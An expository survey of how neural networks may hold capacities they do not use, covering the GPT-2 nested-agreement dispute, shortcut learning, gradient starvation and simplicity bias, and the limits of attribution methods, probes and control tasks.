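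One suggestion is that if a language model has a competence, it is natural to look for it in the probabilities the model assigns to sentences, and to treat its prompted answers as performance. Ziv and colleagues object that a sentence can be likely but ungrammatical, such as "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", or grammatical but unlikely, such as a deeply nested sentence. They doubt that prompting is any better at revealing what a model treats as grammatical, but allow that studies of the model's internal workings might one day reveal it.

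*XCOMPS* (2025), a test of conceptual knowledge in several languages, treats prompted answers as performance, what probes find in internal activity as competence, and sentence probabilities as something in between. Probes can detect cues that a model does not use, and even cues in an untrained network. A successful probe is therefore not enough to establish competence, whereas sentence probabilities are at least part of the model's own output.

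### The dispute over nested agreement

Lakretz and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-2, an early transformer language model, on agreement between subjects and verbs. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man holds are red", "holds" must agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". The largest version was almost always right. The researchers then lengthened the inner clause, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". When the inner subject ("man") was singular and the nouns before and after it were plural, all the models did worse than chance on the inner verb, preferring "hold" to "holds" more than half the time. People also make more errors on such sentences, but they did better than chance in an earlier experiment in Italian.

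Millière (2024), *Language Models as Models of Language*, recounts that Andrew Lampinen thought the comparison between people and language models was unfair because the people had received instructions, practice examples and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. Lampinen gave another language model, Chinchilla, a few example sentences before each test, and it outperformed people even on the hardest sentences. He also reanalysed the human results and found that, even after training, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures.

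Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so its success does not show how GPT-2 would have done with examples. But size alone probably does not explain Chinchilla's success, because GPT-3, which is also much larger than GPT-2, did no better than chance in the condition where GPT-2 had failed.

The two replies to Katzir classify GPT-2's failure differently. Lakretz and colleagues had compared the probabilities of the right and wrong verbs, which is where Hu and Levy look for competence, so by that measure the failure would be one of competence. Millière and Rathkopf count the missing examples as an extra demand of the task, which would make the failure one of performance. Their criterion is that a demand is separate from the capacity if it causes failure through parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. That is hard to test without looking inside the model. Researchers disagree,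 for example, about whether models that fail at analogies in a scrambled alphabet can't reason by analogy or just can't count letters reliably.

Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, but they may give the model a new ability as well as reveal one it already had. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by using examples that explain the task but do not contain the structure under test. Amouyal and colleagues did this, and GPT-4.1 still answered 90 percent of the questions about doubly nested sentences correctly. Their questions tested comprehension rather than agreement, so the result does not settle the dispute about GPT-2, but it does show that a later model could understand such sentences without seeing similar ones in the prompt.

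Millière doubts that better prompts and matched conditions capture the linguists' distinction between lasting knowledge and temporary interference, and finds closer parallels to it inside networks. A model may represent a grammatical feature wrongly on one occasion, then answer correctly once researchers adjust its internal activity. Or a general method may compete with a cruder one to determine the answer, even in a fully trained network. In both cases, the evidence for the capacity comes from inside the model that failed. Millière also warns against expecting near-perfect scores from networks while excusing people's mistakes as performance errors.

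### Whether a retrained network is a different system

Giving a model more computation or a better prompt does not change its weights, but retraining does. Firestone relies on evidence from retraining to argue that image networks could have used shape all along but did not "until their environment invited it". An obvious objection is that different weights make the retrained network a different system, so its success is not evidence about the original network.

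Firestone's own example of an English speaker listening to Mandarin makes this objection harder to answer. Firestone says the speaker fails to understand because the relevant knowledge is missing. But the sounds reach the speaker's ears just as the cat's outline reaches the network, and both the speaker and the network could succeed after suitable training. So unless the English speaker is already competent in Mandarin, the success of a retrained network does not show that the original network was competent to use shape.

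The difference in how much training they need does not justify treating the network and the Mandarin learner differently. Firestone notes that adding noise such as blur and colour distortion to the training pictures is enough to make networks favour shape, while learning Mandarin takes years. But a person can learn a single Mandarin word in a minute, and that does not mean they already knew it.

A better defence is that the original network may already have computed the animal's outline without using it. It would then be more like a listener who understands Mandarin but judges a speaker only by tone of voice. To show this, researchers would need evidence from the original network, such as an intervention on its internal activity or a test with silhouettes.

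The two verdicts can both be correct if they are about different things. Firestone was answering claims about image networks in general, including the claim of a "crucial divergence" between artificial and biological vision. If a network of the same design uses shape after retraining, the design does not prevent the use of shape. The verdict about Mandarin concerns what one person knows at one time. The equivalent question about networks is whether the original trained model could already use shape, and retraining does not answer it.

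Even if we call the retrained network the same system, its competence after retraining does not show that it had that competence before. A person who learns Mandarin remains the same person, but this does not mean they already understood it. Retraining also cannot address Katzir's objection, which concerns a model with fixed weights.

Claims about what an architecture can learn depend on the training data, as the experiments on parity showed. Ziv and colleagues estimate that one version of the language model Llama was trained on as much language as a person would hear in more than 800,000 years. If such a model masters a rule of grammar, this does not show that its architecture could learn the rule from the amount of language a child hears.

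## Why training leaves a usable cue unused

Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change would lower the loss on the training examples, so a network may not use a cue that those examples never required. The cue may be absent from the training data, never vary, vary without any bearing on the answer, or be redundant because another cue already gives the answer.

### Absent, irrelevant and redundant cues

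In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) calls these "dead pixels". In the networks it studies, which have a probability distribution over their weights, the weights attached to dead pixels keep the distribution they had before training. A cue can also be present but constant. Ravichander and colleagues, for example, trained models only on past-tense sentences, so tense never varied.

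An irrelevant cue varies independently of the answer. For example, colour is irrelevant when a network sorts pictures by shape and every shape comes in every colour.

Redundant cues are common in natural data. In photographs, an object's size and vertical position can both indicate its distance. In experimental psychology, *Unintended cue learning* describes rats that seem to have learned to tell colours apart but fail once the experimenter controls for the smell of the paint. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a cue that predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere.

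A cue can be redundant in one training set and necessary in another. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, describes small networks that learned to judge invented applications for a benefit paid to pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. One of the six conditions applicants had to meet was living less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse was an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse was an out-patient.

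In one kind of training set, ineligible applicants usually failed several conditions, so a network could be right 98.95 percent of the time by checking only four of the six conditions. In the other kind, each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. The researchers then tested the networks on applications whose outcome depended on a single condition.

| Training set | Ordinary test (percent correct) | Only age and sex decide | Only distance decides |
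|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 examples, several failures each | 99.0 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400 examples, one failure each | 96.1 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 examples, several failures each | 99.8 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 examples, one failure each | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

All the networks had the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain why some of them ignored distance. Training on about twenty times as many examples of the first kind raised accuracy on the distance test only from 50 to 64 percent. Networks trained on a smaller set of the second kind did much better.

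### Two redundant cues in numbers

The simplest network that can show this effect is a logistic classifier with two inputs. The right answer y is +1 or −1. Cue A always equals 3y and cue B always equals y, so either cue alone determines the answer, but A is three times as large. The classifier learns the weights a and b, computes the score a·A + b·B, and answers +1 if the score is positive.

Its loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is y times the score. Here m = 3a + b. If p = 1/(1 + e^m) is the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong answer, the gradients are:

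∂L/∂a = −3p and ∂L/∂b = −p

Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the first step raises a to 1.5 and b to 0.5. The margin is now 5 and p has fallen to 0.0067, so the second step adds only 0.020 to a and 0.0067 to b. Every step adds three times as much to a as to b, so the weights stay in the ratio 3:1. Because A is also three times as large as B, their contributions to the score, 3a and b, are in the ratio 9:1.

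| Test input | A | B | Score after one step | Answer | Probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 3 | 1 | 5.0 | +1 | 99% |
| Cues conflict | 3 | −1 | 4.0 | +1, following A | 98% |
| A is silent | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1, following B | 62% |

Further training raises all three scores in proportion, so the model always follows A when A and B conflict. It still answers correctly when only B is present, just as the earlier toy network identified silhouettes correctly from their outlines.

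A also slows the learning of B, because the gradient for b depends on how wrong the classifier still is, and A has already removed most of the error. After 100 steps, b is about 0.70. If B had been the only cue, p would have stayed large for much longer, and b would have reached about 4.6.

The starting weights matter too. Every step moves the weights in the same direction, raising a three times as much as b, so training never corrects a bad start in any other direction. If a starts at 0 and b at −1, then a is 2.4 and b is −0.2 by the time the margin reaches 7. This classifier is right on every training example but wrong whenever A is absent.

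The same formula covers cues that are absent or irrelevant. For any input x, the gradient of the loss with respect to its weight is −y·x·p. If x is zero in every example, the gradient is always zero and the weight keeps its starting value. If x is constant but not zero, its weight changes, but this shifts every score by the same amount, so the classifier learns nothing about what a change in x would mean. If x is centred on zero and varies independently of the answer, y·x is positive as often as negative, and the updates to its weight cancel out on average.

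### A large cue can beat a perfect one

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples. One input, always +1 or −1, predicted the label perfectly. Another was ten times as large but predicted the label only 90 percent of the time, and the other 298 inputs were random noise. The trained classifier labeled every training example correctly. On a test in which the large input was wrong 90 percent of the time, the classifier scored below 40 percent, although the first input still predicted every label.

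Training leaves a usable cue unused because of which perfect solution gradient descent finds among many. With this loss, it approaches the one that reaches a given margin on every example with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Larger inputs need smaller weights to reach the same margin. In the two-cue example, a margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 on B alone or 1/3 on A alone, and the combination with the smallest sum of squares is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Puli and colleagues' classifier handled the roughly 100 training examples that contradicted the large cue by fitting their noise, which did not help on new examples.

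Puli and colleagues also proved that if a linear classifier has fewer inputs than training examples and reaches exactly the same margin on every example, it must rely on the perfect cue alone. In their image and language experiments, loss functions that discourage overly large margins reduced shortcut learning. This suggests that models neglected the perfect cue partly because of the loss, not just the data.

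### Gradient starvation

In a logistic classifier, the weaker cue has its own weight, which grows from the first training step. But in a deeper network, a cue acts through weights in successive layers, and the gradient for each weight depends on the others.

Suppose that A and B each reach the output through a separate hidden unit, so that two weights multiply each cue, and all four weights start at 0.1. The gradient on each weight in a pair is proportional to the other weight, so with small steps each pair grows exponentially, and A's exponent is three times B's. When the product of A's weights has risen from 0.01 to 1, the product of B's has reached only about 0.046. The ratio of A's contribution to B's is then about 65:1 instead of 9:1.

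*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues give a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two interacting features of unequal strength, in networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights.

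Their simplest experiment used points in a plane that formed two interlocking curved groups. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, and neither longer training nor several standard remedies changed this.

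In a second experiment, networks sorted handwritten digits into low and high. The researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong and coloured the digits to match the label 80 or 90 percent of the time. Ordinary training gave 91.1 percent accuracy on the training pictures and 23.7 percent on test pictures in which colour usually indicated the wrong label. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0 percent.

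Colour was the more reliable cue in the coloured training set, so relying on it was reasonable, but a network could have learned much more about shape from the same pictures. Pezeshki and colleagues showed this by adding a penalty on large outputs, which kept colour alone from reducing the loss almost to zero. Test accuracy rose to 68.4 percent. The network still followed colour on blank pictures as much as the ordinary network did, but it had also learned enough about shape to override colour. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test pictures, so the experiment shows that shape could be learned but doesn't show how well the method would work in practice.

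### Simplicity bias

Training can also leave a cue unused because using it requires a more complicated rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's complexity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to use it perfectly. In the paper's simplest cue, positive values meant one answer and negative values meant the other. In a "5-slab" cue, the values fell into five separate bands that alternated between the two answers, so a classifier needed four boundaries.

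Researchers trained several kinds of network on examples with one simple cue and 49 slab cues, each of which gave the answer perfectly. Scrambling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the slab cues had no effect, even in a test with 249 of them. When the researchers removed the simple cue from the training data, the same kinds of network learned the slab cues and reached 100 percent accuracy.

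These networks differ from the logistic classifier, in which B still affected the score when the cues conflicted. Shah and colleagues found that scrambling the slab cues left both the networks' scores and their answers essentially unchanged. The architecture could learn these cues, but the trained models did not use them even slightly.

The same thing happened with four image networks trained on pictures that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. The networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

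The bias persisted when the simple cue was less reliable. Networks could have reached 100 percent accuracy with the 7-slab cues, but they reached only about 95 percent because they relied on a simple cue that was right 95 percent of the time. The neglected cues carried information the simple cue lacked, so ignoring them caused avoidable mistakes even on test examples just like the training ones.

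Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that early demonstrations like these used partly artificial data, in which features are easier to define. The demonstrations show that extreme neglect of a cue is possible, but not how common it is in natural data.

### Predictivity and availability

Size and simplicity both make a cue easier for a network to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease "availability" and distinguish it from "predictivity", how reliably the cue indicates the right answer. They built data sets to vary the two separately. One cue was right 90 percent of the time, and the other was right no more often. To make a cue more available, they multiplied it by a larger number before mixing both cues into 100 inputs. The scaling adds no information, so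 an ideal classifier would ignore it.

When two cues were each right 90 percent of the time, networks trained on 3,200 examples favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred that cue even when it was less reliable than the other. This bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with non-linear hidden units than in linear ones.

Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, while Puli and colleagues found a strong one, probably because their data differed. If both cues are sometimes wrong, as in Hermann's data, the loss has a single lowest point, which a linear classifier can reach whatever the scale of the cues. If one cue is perfect, many settings can bring the loss as close to zero as we like, and the scale of the cues affects which one training approaches.

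They also derived an approximate rule for a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger a·μ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ is its average strength relative to its noise. A cue that is right 90 percent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85 percent of the time has μ = 1.04. So the less reliable cue has more influence if its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other.

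In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, an image network favoured the larger object even when its colour was the less reliable cue. Background has a similar advantage in photographs of birds. When the background suggested the wrong type of bird, networks did better if researchers had shrunk the background or removed its colour.

Availability is harder to separate from predictivity in a network that is already learning. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of shortcuts in trained models and found that shortcuts more strongly correlated with the right answer were more available.

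### Which cues training strengthens

Probing an untrained network gives some indication of which cues are available. Hermann and Lampinen made pictures from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Probes could decode colour most easily from untrained networks, then shape, then texture. Training made the property that the task required easier to decode and the others harder, as we saw with shape and texture, but probes could still decode the others better than chance.

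When two properties each predicted the answer perfectly, networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. The less favoured property was sometimes harder to decode from the trained network than from the untrained one.

In another test, one property was perfectly reliable and a second agreed with it only some of the time. Training suppressed the second property by almost the same amount at every level of agreement below about 90 percent. At about 90 percent, the second property became slightly easier to read than it had been before training.

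The order in which a network learns features explains part of why training leaves a usable cue unused. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that the gap between an easy and a hard feature narrows if the network learns the hard one first, but does not attribute the whole gap to learning order.

### Redundant cues in language models

Language models can often answer a question either from knowledge stored in their weights or from text in the prompt. If both give the same answer in training, either one is enough. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested whether models with about seven billion weights followed a prompt that contradicted what the models had learned earlier. They tracked this during instruction fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. In one model, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from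 about 30 to 60 percent, then fell to around 35 percent as training continued, while the model's scores on standard tests kept improving.

The explanation resembles gradient starvation. When a passage about an unknown person called Emmy is the only source for what instrument she plays, the example has a high loss at first and teaches the model to read the prompt. Once the model has learned this, the gradients from such examples shrink. Examples in which the prompt repeats a familiar fact, such as that Einstein played the violin, then dominate the gradient, and the model can lower their loss further by relying on what it already knows. The model's use of the prompt also declined when the training data contained only examples that depended on the prompt, so examples of pure recall were not the cause.

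Training can also cause the opposite neglect. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on exam questions, each paired with eight documents. Models trained with more documents from the question's field later did better when given helpful documents, but worse when given misleading documents or none. The training documents had reduced the need to store the knowledge in the weights.

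Larger models still learn accidental cues. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, fine-tuned on the same examples. In those examples, the phrase "Write a Python function" happened to appear with answers that had no friendly introduction. The smallest model learned such patterns most consistently, but all three learned them to a significant degree.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found signs of shortcuts in current models on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After removing nouns, it found that the three most robust models held up better on items they could solve from the second sentence alone. Removing function words had the opposite effect.

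### When neglect is efficient and when it is costly

It seems odd to call a network defective for ignoring a cue it does not need. A network large enough to use every pattern in its training data could also learn many accidental ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that a bias towards simple functions is a key reason networks do well on new examples, because the number of possible functions grows exponentially with their complexity. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to find better biases by learning new types of hidden unit. The best units for image classification were nearly identical to the standard ones, but more complex functions worked better for several other tasks.

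In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training data, counting both the rule and the corrections for its mistakes. A complex cue is worth learning only if it shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the rule. Suppose that a simple cue is right 95 percent of the time and a complex one is always right, but describing the complex rule takes 2,000 more bits. Correcting the simple cue takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the complex cue gives the shorter total description after roughly 7,000 examples. If the simple cue is also always right, it needs no corrections, and more data of the same kind never makes the complex cue worth learning.

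This defence assumes that the network will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. Neglecting the other cue becomes a problem if the preferred cue later disappears or misleads, as the documents did in Uzunoglu and colleagues' tests. It may also cause mistakes on a small part of the original data. In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment with photographs of celebrities, a network classified hair as blond or dark with 94.6 percent accuracy overall, but only 40.4 percent for blond men, who made up less than 1 percent of the training pictures. A version of their output penalty raised accuracy for blond men to 83.2 percent, while overall accuracy fell to 91.6 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much mistakes about the rare group matter.

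Even a few exceptions in the training data can lead a model to learn a cue it has neglected. After one step of training, the two-cue classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.0067 on ordinary examples. On an example in which A pointed the wrong way, that probability would be 0.98, so that example would push B's weight up about 147 times as strongly as an ordinary one. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that capable models can overcome simplicity bias this way, because once they have fully learned the shortcut, the few examples that contradict it supply most of the remaining gradient. But Puli and colleagues' classifier had about 100 such exceptions and fitted the noise in them instead of learning the neglected cue, so exceptions help only if that cue is easier to learn than the exceptions are to memorise.

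## What explanation methods reveal about a trained network

A network's accuracy on ordinary data does not show which of several redundant cues it relies on. To find out, researchers score the importance of each part of an input, change the input and measure how the output changes, or read and alter the network's internal activity. Some of these methods can show that a trained model encodes a cue, and others can show that it uses one, but several also assign importance to inputs that carry no information or do not affect the model's output.

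### Three ways to score an input

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, contributed to the output. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses what these scores mean in a problem with only two inputs. In a version with simple numbers, the right answer z is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and an unrelated noise n is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2. Input 1 is z + n and input 2 is only n, as if one microphone recorded a voice and a hum while another recorded only the hum.

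Input 2 alone carries no information about the answer, and the best guess from input 1 alone is right two-thirds of the time. But a model that subtracts input 2 from input 1 recovers z exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the weight on input 2, which is pure noise, is equal in magnitude to the weight on input 1, which contains the signal. Statisticians call input 2 a suppressor variable, because it helps only by cancelling noise in another input.

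If z is 1 and n is −2, then input 1 is −1, input 2 is −2, and the output is −1 − (−2) = 1.

A gradient method calculates how fast the output changes as each input changes. It works backwards through the network, as training does, but does not change the weights. In a linear model the gradient equals the weights, so the scores are 1 and −1 for every example.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output value and divides it among the units that feed the output. It then divides each unit's share among the units below, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Under the basic rule, unit j passes to unit i the share

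R(i ← j) = R(j) · c(i, j) / Σₖ c(k, j)

where R(j) is unit j's own share and c(i, j) is what unit i contributed to unit j's sum, its value times the weight. Here the contributions are −1 and 2 and the output is 1, so the scores are also −1 and 2. The input that contains the signal gets a negative score, and the noise gets a positive one.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Inputs join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change it makes to v(S), the model's average output when the inputs in S are fixed and the rest vary. The Shapley value averages that credit over all M! orders in which M inputs can join:

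φᵢ = (1/M!) · Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

where S_R contains the inputs that join before i in order R. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish two ways of letting the rest vary. Interventional Shapley values draw them independently of the fixed inputs. Observational Shapley values draw only combinations that occur together in the data.

The interventional scores in the example are again −1 and 2. For the observational scores, fixing only input 1 at −1 leaves two equally likely cases, z = 1 with n = −2 and z = −1 with n = 0, so the average output is 0. Fixing only input 2 also gives an average of 0, and fixing both gives 1. The average therefore changes only when the second of the two inputs is fixed, whichever that is, so averaging over both orders gives each input a score of one half.

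| Method | Input 1 (signal plus noise) | Input 2 (noise alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | −1 | 2 |
| Shapley, interventional | −1 | 2 |
| Shapley, observational | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling the input across examples | 50 points | 33 points |
| Covariance of the input with the output | 1 | 0 |

Only the last method, which Wilming and colleagues call the "pattern" approach, gives the noise no credit.

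### Whether a suppressor's score is a mistake

Wilming and colleagues propose that an input can be important only if it has a statistical association with the right answer. By that standard, every method in the table except the last is wrong about input 2. But the model depends on input 2, since its accuracy falls by a third without it. The standard would also make both bits of the exclusive-or function unimportant, although together they determine the answer.

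The scores correctly describe the model's arithmetic but do not identify cues. A high score does not show that an input carries information about the answer, and a zero from the pattern approach does not show that the model ignores the input. Confusing the two can matter in practice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor may change a model's prediction about a patient without affecting the patient's condition.

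In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) compared the weights of every neuron in the image network VGG16 with a direction learned from the data. The learned direction captured more of the information in the neuron's input than the weights did, so deep networks seem to contain many weights that largely serve to cancel distracting patterns. In simulations, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that LRP, permutation tests and SHAP all assigned importance to suppressors, which are inputs that help a model only by cancelling noise in other inputs. It also cautions that the size of the problem in real applications is hard to estimate.

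### The watermark experiment

In a well-known success for attribution, LRP was applied to a network that told horses from cars. It highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one of the two classes. Many researchers took this as proof that attribution can expose shortcuts. In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested in *Feature salience* whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

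The experiment used 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs to train convolutional networks. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it was a cue for "dog". In another, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and in a third it never appeared. Twenty-five networks were trained on each kind of set and tested on all three kinds. The table gives the percentage of dog–cat pairs in which the network gave the dog picture the higher score for "dog".

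| Training pictures | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermark on half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first group of networks used the watermark, since their scores fell when it stopped indicating the animal. The second group did not use it as a cue.

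Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, to test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average attribution score inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. For all three groups of networks, this ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been a cue or uninformative in training explained only 2 to 3 percent.

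The scores reflected how the picture looked. A simple edge-detecting filter, which has no access to the network, produced similar maps. When the researchers reversed the brightness encoding so that dark pixels had high values, the pictures and the networks' accuracy hardly changed, but two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it.

The study used one type of network and the methods' default settings, and the cats and dogs themselves may have scored as highly as the watermark. High scores from the third group are not entirely wrong, because an unfamiliar watermark lowered those networks' accuracy a little. All five methods gave slightly higher scores when the watermark had been a cue, but someone looking at a single map could not have told whether a network used the watermark as a cue.

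### True to the model or true to the data

The choice between the two kinds of Shapley value matters most for cues that a model does not use. The earlier toy network has weight 0 on the outline and 2 on the skin. For an ordinary cat, the interventional values are 0 for the outline and 2 for the skin. The observational values are both 1, because in ordinary photographs the outline predicts the skin and therefore the output.

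Chen and colleagues show the same effect in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero observational value, because it is correlated with inputs that the model did use.

Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional values are "true to the model" and observational values "true to the data", and that the right choice depends on the question. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what would change this bank's model. When they replaced applicants' highest-scoring features with average values, the predicted risk of default fell much faster if the features were ranked by interventional values than by observational ones. A biologist needs to know which genes affect a drug's success, whether or not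 the model uses them. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes mattered, the model used only a few genes from each correlated group. Observational values identified more of the 40 because they also gave credit to genes the model didn't use.

To find out whether a trained network uses a cue, we need attribution values that are true to the model. Computing them involves drawing input features independently, which creates combinations that never occur in the data, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. The network may respond erratically to these combinations.

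Values that are true to one model do not carry over to another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The toy network shows why, because it has two equally good solutions, one that relies on the outline and one that relies on the skin. A complete ranking that is faithful to both must put the outline first for one and the skin first for the other, so it is not stable.

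Attribution is also a poor guide to how a model would behave if a cue changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) considers methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up in certain standard ways. It proves that even for moderately flexible models, such scores do not guarantee better predictions of this behaviour than random guessing without strong further assumptions about the data or the training.

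### Changing the cue in the input

Researchers can avoid that problem by changing the cue and running the model again. Attribution is still useful for suggesting which cue to change.

Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, trained an image network on spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency in a sound is at each moment. The network identified the gender of speakers who were not in its training data with 95.9 percent accuracy. LRP attributed its decisions mostly to low frequencies, which suggested that it was using the pitch of the voice. To test this, the researchers stretched or compressed the frequency axis so that each voice's pitch roughly matched the other gender's. Accuracy fell to 20.3 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, because the network now named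 the other gender for most voices. The change also moved the resonances of the vocal tract, so the result shows that the network used the position of frequencies but not that it used pitch alone.

Deleting parts of the input is less precise. Becker and colleagues trained another network to recognise spoken digits from the raw sound wave, then set 1 percent of the wave's samples to zero. Accuracy fell from 92.5 percent to 77 percent when the samples were chosen by LRP and to 92 percent when they were chosen at random. But zeroing the loudest samples, which requires no information from the network, lowered accuracy to 85 percent, about half the drop seen with LRP. The altered waves are also unlike anything in training, which may itself cause errors.

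The input format limits which cues attribution scores can reveal. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainability for Speech Models* that scores on a sound wave can show when something important happened but reveal little about which frequencies mattered. Altering the pitch and running the network again can test whether the network uses pitch, whatever the input format.

A cue-conflict test makes two cues that normally agree point to different answers, as in the picture of the cat with elephant skin. The researcher builds many such inputs and counts how many answers follow each cue. The watermark experiment included a mild version of this test. When the watermark appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, it pointed to the wrong animal half the time, and the scores of networks that had learned to use it fell from 92.3 to 79.0. Removing the watermark lowered their scores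 only to 86.3, because a missing cue is less misleading than a false one.

A conflict shows only which cue wins. As the toy network's success with silhouettes showed, researchers also need to test the losing cue alone.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe can show whether a cue that does not affect the network's answer is still present inside it, which tests on the input cannot. But a successful probe may have learned part of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by adding a deliberately meaningless task. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be label 12. A probe can learn these labels only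 by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (percent correct) | Random labels (percent correct) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

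Later work has questioned whether a control task measures only the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.5 percent on random labels. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the representation, which can itself help with random labels, for example by preserving which word is which. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting accuracy and complexity together, because researchers can make a probe look good on either one alone.

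Control tasks remain standard, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for probes. Researchers now also design controls for specific shortcuts a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

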